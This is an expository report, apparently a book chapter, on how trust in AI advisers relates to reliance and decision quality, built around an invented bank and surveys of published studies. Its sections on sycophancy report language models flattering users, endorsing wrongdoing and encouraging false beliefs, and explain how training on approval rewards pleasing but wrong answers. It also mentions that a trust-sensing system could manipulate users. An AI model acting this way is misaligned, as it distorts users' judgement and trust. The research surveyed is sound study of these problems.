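People may trust advice more when it sounds like an expert's than when it sounds like a friend's. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 adults in the United States the same personal finance recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. When participants ranked all three styles, they tended to prefer the planner's, even without a label identifying the writer. Since the recommendations were the same, the preference did not depend on the quality of the advice. The researchers measured only ratings and intentions, and they used advice they had checked for accuracy, but anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a certified planner,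 even when its advice is wrong.

Warmth can also make the advice itself worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

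The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm versions were wrong about 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. It was about 12 points when the user said they were sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so the problem came from the warmth and not from retraining in general. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests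 could easily have missed the problem.

The researchers tested only the models' answers, not how people used them, but the invented bank can illustrate how less accurate answers might affect decisions. Suppose a warmer system is right in 78% of files instead of 85%, and officers follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. Their accuracy falls from 89.5% to 87.4%. If the warmth also made officers more likely to follow all of its advice, accuracy would fall further, because the system is now less accurate than they are.

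### Flattery

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. Such a system gives people hardly any advice to accept or reject. If it always repeats the user's own answer, the user's final accuracy is the same as it would have been without the system. The user may still become more confident by mistaking the repeated answer for an independent opinion.

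Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery is when people ask AI for personal advice. Across 11 language models, the replies endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people's replies did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The team tested the models between March and August 2025, according to its 2025 preprint, so newer models may behave differently.

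They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got flattery and people who got criticism:

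| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

The first four rows are the kind of measures a company would put in a customer satisfaction report, and the flattering AI did better on all of them. Yet after talking to it, people were less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

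In a third experiment, Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies less and rated them lower when they were labelled as AI, but flattery changed their view of the dispute about as much under either label. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest.

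An important weakness of the comparison is that no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without that group, some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them surer. In the real disputes, the researchers also heard only one side, and some participants may well have been in the right. The evidence that flattery worsened people's judgement is therefore stronger for the imagined disputes, where the forum had at least given a verdict.

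### Approval ratings in real use

People in an experiment know they are being studied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how people rated ordinary conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. The researchers used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could undermine the user's judgement by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions, for example by scripting messages to a partner word for word.

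Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to encourage false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds received a thumbs up more often than the average interaction did.

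The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average when people had sent a message written by the chatbot and regretted it, but above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief. This is probably because someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot has helped them see the truth. Approval ratings are therefore least useful for detecting mistakes that users don't notice.

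These data can't show that people prefer such conversations because of what makes them risky. Only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The classifier also made mistakes.

### How training can reward a pleasing answer

Approval also matters because developers use it to train models. In a common method, people choose the reply they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Because the preference model is trained on people's choices, it can give a high score to a false reply if it's the kind people prefer.

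Suppose a chatbot produces two replies to a question, one right but unwelcome and the other wrong but pleasing. In this invented example, one rater in five can tell which is right and chooses it. Of the others, 70% choose the pleasing one. The wrong reply then wins 56% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7), and the preference model learns to score it higher. If two raters in five could tell, the wrong reply would win only 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Answers that are easy to check therefore help in training for the same reason they help a loan officer.

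Training on raters' preferences can reinforce explanations, a confident tone and warmth if raters like them. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want a flattering product. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make one, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the AI that flattered them. Cheng and colleagues think that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic.

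Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that would undermine the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common the risky replies were, a weaker effect than the thumbs data might suggest. A developer who wants fewer such replies will therefore have to aim for that separately.

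Developers now try to make their systems less sycophantic. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a public backlash over its sycophancy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have and, it says, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Amanda Askell, the document's main author, explained its approach to flattery in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She said that it was "OK" for Claude to tell people something hard to hear, as long as it wasn't harsh, and that doing so was a way of caring for them. She also said that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

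A written rule like this gives developers a target other than the user's approval, but they still have to test whether a model meets it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports one such test. Anthropic looked at the situations in which Claude tended to flatter people who asked about their relationships, and created training examples from them. By the company's own measurements, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often in such conversations as Opus 4.6. The test measured only the model's replies, so it would take a study like Cheng and colleagues' to find out whether users judged their disputes any better.

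### The case for a pleasant manner

A reasonable defense of giving an AI an appealing manner is that good advice is useless if people won't listen to it. If an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, even a feature that makes them more likely to accept all its advice, right or wrong, will improve their accuracy. For example, if the AI is 30 percentage points more accurate than they are, accepting its advice 10 percentage points more often raises their accuracy by 3 points.

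The argument is even stronger for people who don't use the advice. An officer at the invented bank who never looks at the system's recommendations decides 80% of files correctly. If a friendlier screen persuaded that officer to read the recommendations, and the officer judged them as well as colleagues do, the officer's accuracy would rise to 89.5%. The gain would come from considering the advice, and the officer would still decide when to follow it.

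Evidence that warmth wins trust is lacking. In their experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from whether the replies supported the participant. Flattery significantly increased people's wish to use the AI again, but a warm, human-like tone did not. Yazan and colleagues also did not find that warmth raised trust. Neither experiment followed people over weeks of real use, when a curt or irritating system might well drive them away.

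In the same experiment, criticism in a friendly tone affected people's view of the dispute about as much as criticism in a neutral tone. Designers may therefore not have to choose between kindness and candour. The bank's system could be polite to the loan officer while pointing to the entry in the caterer's accounts that most needs checking.

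## What adoption programmes count and what they miss

An employer can get its staff to use AI more without changing the system. In a typical adoption programme, the employer buys licences, trains staff, and asks enthusiasts in each department to show colleagues what the tool can do. If use stays low, managers may set a target or make use compulsory.

Managers mostly judge whether an adoption programme is working by figures the software produces automatically. These include log-ins, weekly active users, the number of prompts (the questions and instructions people type) and the acceptance rate (the share of the AI's suggestions that people accept). Many employers also ask staff how satisfied they are.

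Suppose the invented bank runs such a programme. After three months, 92% of its loan officers use the AI system every week, they accept 88% of its recommendations, and they rate their satisfaction with it at 4.3 out of 5. The officer who wrongly refused the caterer is one of the active users, and the refusal counts as an accepted recommendation. The mistake therefore slightly raised the acceptance rate and did not change the other two figures.

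### Usage targets

In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture began tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools each week. It told them it would consider only regular users for leadership posts, as Burleigh (2026) reports in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*. Staff in 12 European countries were exempt. Another consulting firm, KPMG, now assesses employees' use of AI in their annual reviews, and the home-security company Ring requires applicants for promotion to explain how they use it.

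Some employers have paid staff for how much they use AI. The London law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a shared bonus of £1 million if they entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot within a year. According to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026), the 1,200 staff reached the target four months early. The firm's chief executive said that "we were less concerned about what they did with it", because the aim in the first year was to get people to use the technology. Staff will earn the next bonus by gaining accreditations in a training scheme.

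Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and ranked staff on internal leaderboards by the number of tokens they used. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage.) The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* describes how some employees then automated unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Amazon said the numbers didn't count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them anyway. The company later took the leaderboards offline, and a senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

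A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard covering about 85,000 colleagues, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). The employee took it down two days after the press reported on it, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) article. Meta says it judges staff on the impact they achieve with AI, not how much they use it, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026).

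Anecdotes like these can't show how common gaming is. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured it at a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The mandate led many more people to try the assistant for the first time. But employees' monthly counts clustered at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

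The company then revised its incentives and halved the target to 100. Because branches made the change at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare those that had made it with those that hadn't yet. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries. If these percentages applied to the same 1,000 queries, the useless ones would have dropped from 310 to about 40, and the useful ones only from 690 to about 660.

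Monthly sales by the company's sales staff rose by 7%. Sales don't measure decision quality, and the company changed its incentives and its target together, so nobody can attribute the rise to the lower number alone. Still, the query count fell by 30%, which a manager who looked only at that count would have recorded as a setback.

### A theory that ends at use

Managers who measure adoption by counting use follow, often unknowingly, a theory that information-systems researchers developed in the 1980s. Fred Davis set out its main ideas in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would take no effort.

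In the technology acceptance model, these two beliefs shape a person's attitude to using the system, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. Davis adapted this sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein's framework, which Lee and See later used for trust. In his first study, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a system, and perceived ease of use at 0.45.

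The model does not measure whether people did their jobs better. Perceived usefulness is only a belief, and people can be wrong about what helps them, as they were about the expert-written explanations in the LSAT experiment.

Davis had a good reason to study use. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, which he wrote with Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw, opens with the observation that computer systems "cannot improve organizational performance if they aren't used". At the time, many managers and professionals were refusing to use them. The system in that study was a word processor. People who choose to type their reports on a word processor instead of a typewriter probably benefit, because the program doesn't tell them what to write. But a system that recommends refusing a loan can be wrong, and then using it may do harm.

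### The case for raising trust first

Many employers believe they should first persuade staff to trust AI. They assume that low use comes from low trust, that more trust brings more use, and that more use brings better results.

The best evidence for the first premise is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, participants forecast how well students admitted to a business school would do, using information from the students' applications. They could tie their pay either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Before choosing, some saw how the model's forecasts compared with the actual results.

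Dietvorst and colleagues tested a forecasting model that was more accurate than people but still made mistakes. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If loan officers behave like this, a bank can lose money when they stop using a good system after one bad recommendation.

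This result is a problem for anyone planning a campaign, because the participants who had never seen the model at work were more willing to use it and didn't need persuading. Their confidence would have been at risk later, when they saw the model make errors. If a bank promises its officers a nearly perfect system, the first visible mistake could be more damaging, although the experiments didn't test this.

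Later studies limit how far the finding applies. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people making numerical estimates and forecasts gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result, which suggests that aversion may be more of a problem among professionals than among the public. In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that far more people chose to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly, even though nobody had exaggerated how good it was.

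People also avoid AI for reasons other than distrust. Gong and colleagues cite earlier research finding that workers may prefer their established routines, may not want to spend time learning a new tool, or may fear that showing what AI can do will endanger their jobs. A campaign that convinces people AI is excellent could worsen that fear. One software engineer told The Irish Times that professionals like him should decide which tool suits a task. He may decline to use AI for one task but trust it for others.

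The second premise, that more trust brings more use, has moderate support. The 0.63 correlation between perceived usefulness and use may overstate the link, because Davis measured both from the same people's answers to a questionnaire, and people who say a tool is useful may also be inclined to say they use it. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw followed 107 users and found that their intention to use the word processor, measured after an hour's introduction, correlated at only 0.35 with how much they used it 14 weeks later. Intention therefore explained about 12% of the variation in use (0.35 squared), and trust is less directly related to behaviour than intention is. Spillner and colleagues found an even lower correlation, 0.25, between trust and reliance.

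Managers can also raise use without raising trust. Accenture's senior staff have a reason to log in every week whatever they think of the tools, so their log-ins are weak evidence of their opinion. The mandate at the medical-device company worked the same way. An employer that starts a trust campaign and a usage target in the same month can't tell from the log which one had an effect.

The third premise matters most, because the first two would matter little if using the AI did no good. It tends to hold where an AI is much better than the people it advises, but it can fail where those people are already good at judging when to follow its advice, as in the hypothetical trust campaign.

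### More code, and what became of it

The largest field studies of use and results come from software companies, which record almost every step of their work. These studies measure output more than decisions, but they are a fair test of the third premise.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

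The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Throughput changed little when the officer announced the target. A developer's throughput rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. After controlling for company-wide effects in each month, He and colleagues credit AI with making developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

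Developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Splitting their work into smaller pieces would have shrunk pull requests, but the median size grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that sustained use can raise output, and it supports employers who push for it. The company gave staff unlimited access to AI tools and had a lot of new code to work on, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and those who were already becoming more productive may have used it more.

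The data on reviewers are less encouraging. Each reviewer had about twice as many decisions to make about whether to accept or reject a change. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests that developers submitted in early 2025, they submitted 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. AI reviewers checked 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

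None of this appeared in the count of merged pull requests. It is unclear whether it did harm. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and He and colleagues find no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these checks would miss many defects, security incidents and changes that make code harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster (2.6 times) than pull requests in general (1.8 times), but the records don't show whether the new fixes repaired old bugs or bugs that AI had written.

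Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output from code changes through to finished releases. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

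Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do at each stage, such as review. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace this human effort, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means hardly at all. A simple version of their kind of model shows what follows. Suppose that code and review matter equally, and that each starts at 1:

finished output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × review<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

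The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3), and the equal weights are invented. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level and review stays the same, finished output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The researchers couldn't tell which, and they had no data on software that companies write for their own use.

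An employer would have seen an enormous success if it counted lines of code, a modest one if it counted releases, and possibly nothing if it counted users. For a bank, the equivalent of counting lines of code is counting the files that officers processed with the AI system open.

### What Article 14 requires

The reviewers who approved changes without comment were formally in control of them. Tony Bader, a company co-founder, makes a similar point about business decisions in *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece. He argues that a signature shows who is accountable for a decision but not how far the AI shaped it by ranking the options and setting the default.

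The EU AI Act addresses part of this problem. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy or screen job applicants. The invented bank's system would very likely count as high-risk, since the caterer is self-employed and applied as an individual. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

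The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. It mentions this danger especially for systems that recommend decisions to people. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

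These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

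Article 14 covers what people are able to do, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations they must catch and doesn't mention the opposite error of ignoring good advice. The bank could give every officer a working override button and an hour's training on automation bias, and its officers could still accept almost every mistake. It is unclear whether a regulator would call that effective oversight. The bank would be in a much stronger position if it could show how often its officers catch errors, but none of the figures on its dashboard show this.

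### What a programme would have to record

A bank that wants to know whether its programme changed trust, reliance or decision quality needs separate evidence on each:

| Record | How the bank could collect it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The same questionnaire before and after the programme, with individual answers kept from managers | Whether officers' attitude changed |
| Unaided performance | Hide the recommendation in a small random share of files | How well officers decide alone |
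| Follows and overrides, split by whether the advice was right | Ask for a first answer in some files, and check the advice later | Whether officers follow the right recommendations |
| Planted errors | Insert old files with a recommendation known to be wrong | How often officers catch mistakes |
| Audited outcomes | Have an underwriter reassess a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation | Decision quality |

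Most programmes do not measure how well people decide without the AI. If officers are right in 89% of files with the AI, that could be a gain or a loss, depending on how they would do unaided. Hiding the recommendation in a random sample of files provides this comparison. It also helps keep changes in the applicants from distorting the result, because each week's easy and difficult cases go into both groups. If the unaided score falls over the years, officers may be losing skill.

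The asset manager AllianceBernstein wants its staff to challenge what chatbots tell them. According to The Irish Times, its chief AI officer said the firm asks them how often they overrode the AI, whether they recorded the decision, and whether they were mostly right. These are much better questions than how many prompts they typed. The article doesn't include any results, and staff may be generous if they grade their own overrides.

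Checking only overrides would also miss many of the mistakes. Before the invented bank's trust campaign, its officers decided 895 of 1,000 files correctly. They overrode the AI in 147 files, 51 of them wrongly, and followed it in the other 853, 54 of them wrongly. An auditor who reviewed only the overrides would find fewer than half of the mistakes. The auditor would also see officers only at their most sceptical, and might well advise them to trust the AI more.

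By planting errors, the bank can see what officers do with advice it knows is wrong. Airport security services use the same idea when they project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A manager could take a loan that a customer repaid years ago, change the names, attach a recommendation to refuse, and put the file in an officer's queue, with no applicant waiting for the decision. If officers caught 80% of such errors before a campaign and 10% after it, the bank would know within weeks that something had gone wrong, whatever the satisfaction survey showed.

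The bank needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate reliably. If the officers together see 200 planted errors in a year and catch 65%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. If one officer sees ten of them, the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to rank officers. The bank should therefore use the results to judge the programme rather than individual officers.

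The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If a manager plants only absurd recommendations, officers will catch nearly all of them, and the results will make the bank look safer than it is. Planting too many errors will make officers more watchful than usual. Two hundred among 12,000 files a year is fewer than one in 50, which probably wouldn't change how people work. Staff should know that the tests exist, partly because they will find out anyway.

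### Cost, delay and missing answers

These checks cost more than usage figures, which are nearly free, but they can still be worth the money. Suppose the bank audits 600 of its 12,000 files a year, half of them decided with the AI and half without. At half an hour per file and 60 euros an hour, the audit would cost 18,000 euros, or 1.50 euros for each file the bank decides. A sample of this size would be enough to measure the difference between 80% and 89.5% accuracy to within about six percentage points. Refusing a good customer is the bank's least expensive mistake, at 1,500 euros, so the audit pays for itself if it helps prevent 12 such refusals. An organisation that makes few decisions, or whose mistakes are inexpensive, has less reason to run an audit this large, but it could still plant a few errors.

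A bank may replace its AI system twice before a customer repays a five-year loan, but it can test officers' decisions sooner by having them decide old files with known outcomes again, with and without the AI. For new files, it can get an underwriter's opinion within days and later compare these opinions with actual repayments to see how good a substitute they were.

Refused applicants have no repayment history, so the bank has to rely mostly on the underwriter's judgement. Having two underwriters assess the same files independently would at least show how often experts agree. If they agree on only 80% of refused applicants, the bank shouldn't treat a three-point difference between two versions of its system as meaningful.

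In some work, no one can ever establish the right answer. A company that hires one of two good candidates won't learn how the other would have done. But the AI's advice usually includes factual claims that somebody can check, even if the final choice is a matter of judgement. An experimenter could create a fictional application, leave the candidate's engineering degree out of the AI summary, and see whether the recruiter goes back to the CV. This would show whether recruiters read more than the summary, though not whether the company hires the best people.

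Staff could game these measures too if managers turned them into targets. An officer who needed five overrides a month could reject five sound recommendations, just as employees at the medical-device company retyped the same question to reach 200. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as officers can't tell which errors were planted, because the only way to score well is to find the mistake.

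## Interventions that improve decisions, and their cost in trust and use

If planted errors show that the invented bank's officers accept too many wrong recommendations, the bank has to decide what to change. Any change can affect how officers feel about the system, how much they rely on it and how well they decide, and it can improve one of these while making another worse. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six in which it had no clear effect.

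As a rough test, an intervention helps people tell right advice from wrong if it widens the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. Checklists in medicine and aviation serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with a simulated AI that suggested changes to meals. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

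Some people had no AI help, and others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, give an initial answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it, with a message that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time. With forcing, this fell to 48%. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% achieved on the same meals without AI.

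Over all the meals, though, forcing made no significant difference. People got both choices right 33% of the time with it and 35% without it. The averages for the first choice alone (57% with forcing and 56% without) imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. That five-point loss, on three-quarters of the meals, nearly cancelled a 19-point gain on the rest, where the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to other systems, forcing would raise accuracy by about five points with an AI that was wrong 40% of the time, and lower it by about three with one that was wrong 10% of the time.

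Later tests gave conflicting results on whether forcing reduces over-reliance. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Explanations that left out part of the reasoning reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But in the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had to answer first accepted more wrong predictions.

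Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied cognitive forcing to writing with a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error.

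The group that examined assumptions missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. The ranking was also unstable, since the assumptions group became the least accurate of the four when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks.

### Why people may dislike a design that helps them

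People in the meal experiment found the forcing versions more complex than the immediate display and trusted them slightly less (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91), though the difference in trust could be due to chance. On meals where the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they trusted and liked least.

People notice the effort of thinking first but mostly don't see its benefit. Someone with the 30-second version waited a total of six minutes over 12 scored meals, and on nine of them the AI had found the right ingredient anyway. On the other three, the wait may have prevented a mistake, but people seldom notice when that happens.

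A bank that chose between these screens by staff satisfaction would pick the immediate display, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Similarly, participants in the writing study rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but the group that answered them missed the most errors.

People's ratings of a design are poor evidence of how well they decide with it. Choosing a design because staff dislike it would be as wrong as choosing one because they like it. In the meal experiment, people liked having no AI least, and without it they got both choices right only 17% of the time.

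Dislike matters if people are free to stop using the system. Suppose the invented bank's officers are right in 80% of files when working alone and 89.5% with the current screen, and that a forcing screen would raise this to 91.5%. If more than about 17% of the officers stopped using the system because of it, the bank would make more mistakes than before. A bank that introduces such a screen therefore also needs to track how many officers use the system, or apply the forcing only to files where mistakes are likely or expensive.

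The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully right answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The high scorers gained more but trusted the forcing versions less than the immediate display, while the low scorers trusted both equally.

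### Advice that changes with the user's trust

A system could intervene only when a person's trust is very low or very high, instead of slowing everyone down. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

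Trust predicted whether people then followed the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its incorrect diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. Trust correlated with switching to the AI's answer at 0.80 to 0.95, far above the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found. But the higher correlations are based on the average switch rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

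In the main experiments, people whose trust was below 5 saw an argument for the AI's answer, and people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. A comparison group always saw the answer alone. The headline result, "up to 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance and 20% improvement in decision accuracy", combines figures from different experiments. Supporting arguments at low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, and counter-arguments at high trust improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

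Both figures also exclude most decisions, covering only those where trust was in the extreme range and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across all disagreements the gains were generally smaller, and there was little to gain where the person and the AI agreed from the start. A hospital that adopted the method should therefore not expect 20% more correct diagnoses.

"Inappropriate reliance" here is the share of wrong advice that people followed plus the share of right advice that they rejected. Subtracting this total from 100% gives the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that people followed, which shows how well they told the two apart. In a further experiment, a real language model, Llama 3.1, advised 60 lay people, half of whom also received arguments that depended on their trust. At extreme levels of trust, inappropriate reliance was 68.2% with these arguments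 and 83.5% without them, so the gap was 31.8 points with them and 16.5 without. Accuracy on the same decisions was 67.8% with the arguments and 58.4% without. This suggests that the arguments helped people judge the advice and did not merely make them more or less likely to follow it.

The timing of an intervention seems to matter. Showing doctors supporting arguments on every problem, regardless of their trust, made them less accurate. A forced ten-second pause helped lay people when their trust was high, but a message saying that the AI was thinking did not help them when their trust was low.

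The evidence is limited, with only 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each condition. The arguments may also have changed people's later trust, so the low-trust decisions in the two groups may not have come from comparable people. The method also requires knowing how much a person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's earlier interactions, but none of their five methods could reliably detect very low or very high trust, so the bank would have to keep asking its officers. Participants also learned the right answer after each decision, which the bank's officers couldn't do.

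High trust is sometimes appropriate. A system that is much more accurate than its users may do harm by arguing against its own advice. A system that can tell when someone's trust is low could also use this to persuade them to follow bad advice, and the researchers warn against such manipulation.

### An AI that analyses or objects

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller objects that even with cognitive forcing, the AI explains only its own decision. He proposes that it instead help people examine the options they are considering. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI along these lines. In the study, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics.

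As a recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely, but didn't choose between them. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the person's first answer, even when its own prediction matched that answer. People working alone were right about 80% of the time. The AI was right on 90% of the items for some participants and 65% for others, and all participants knew which level of accuracy their AI had.

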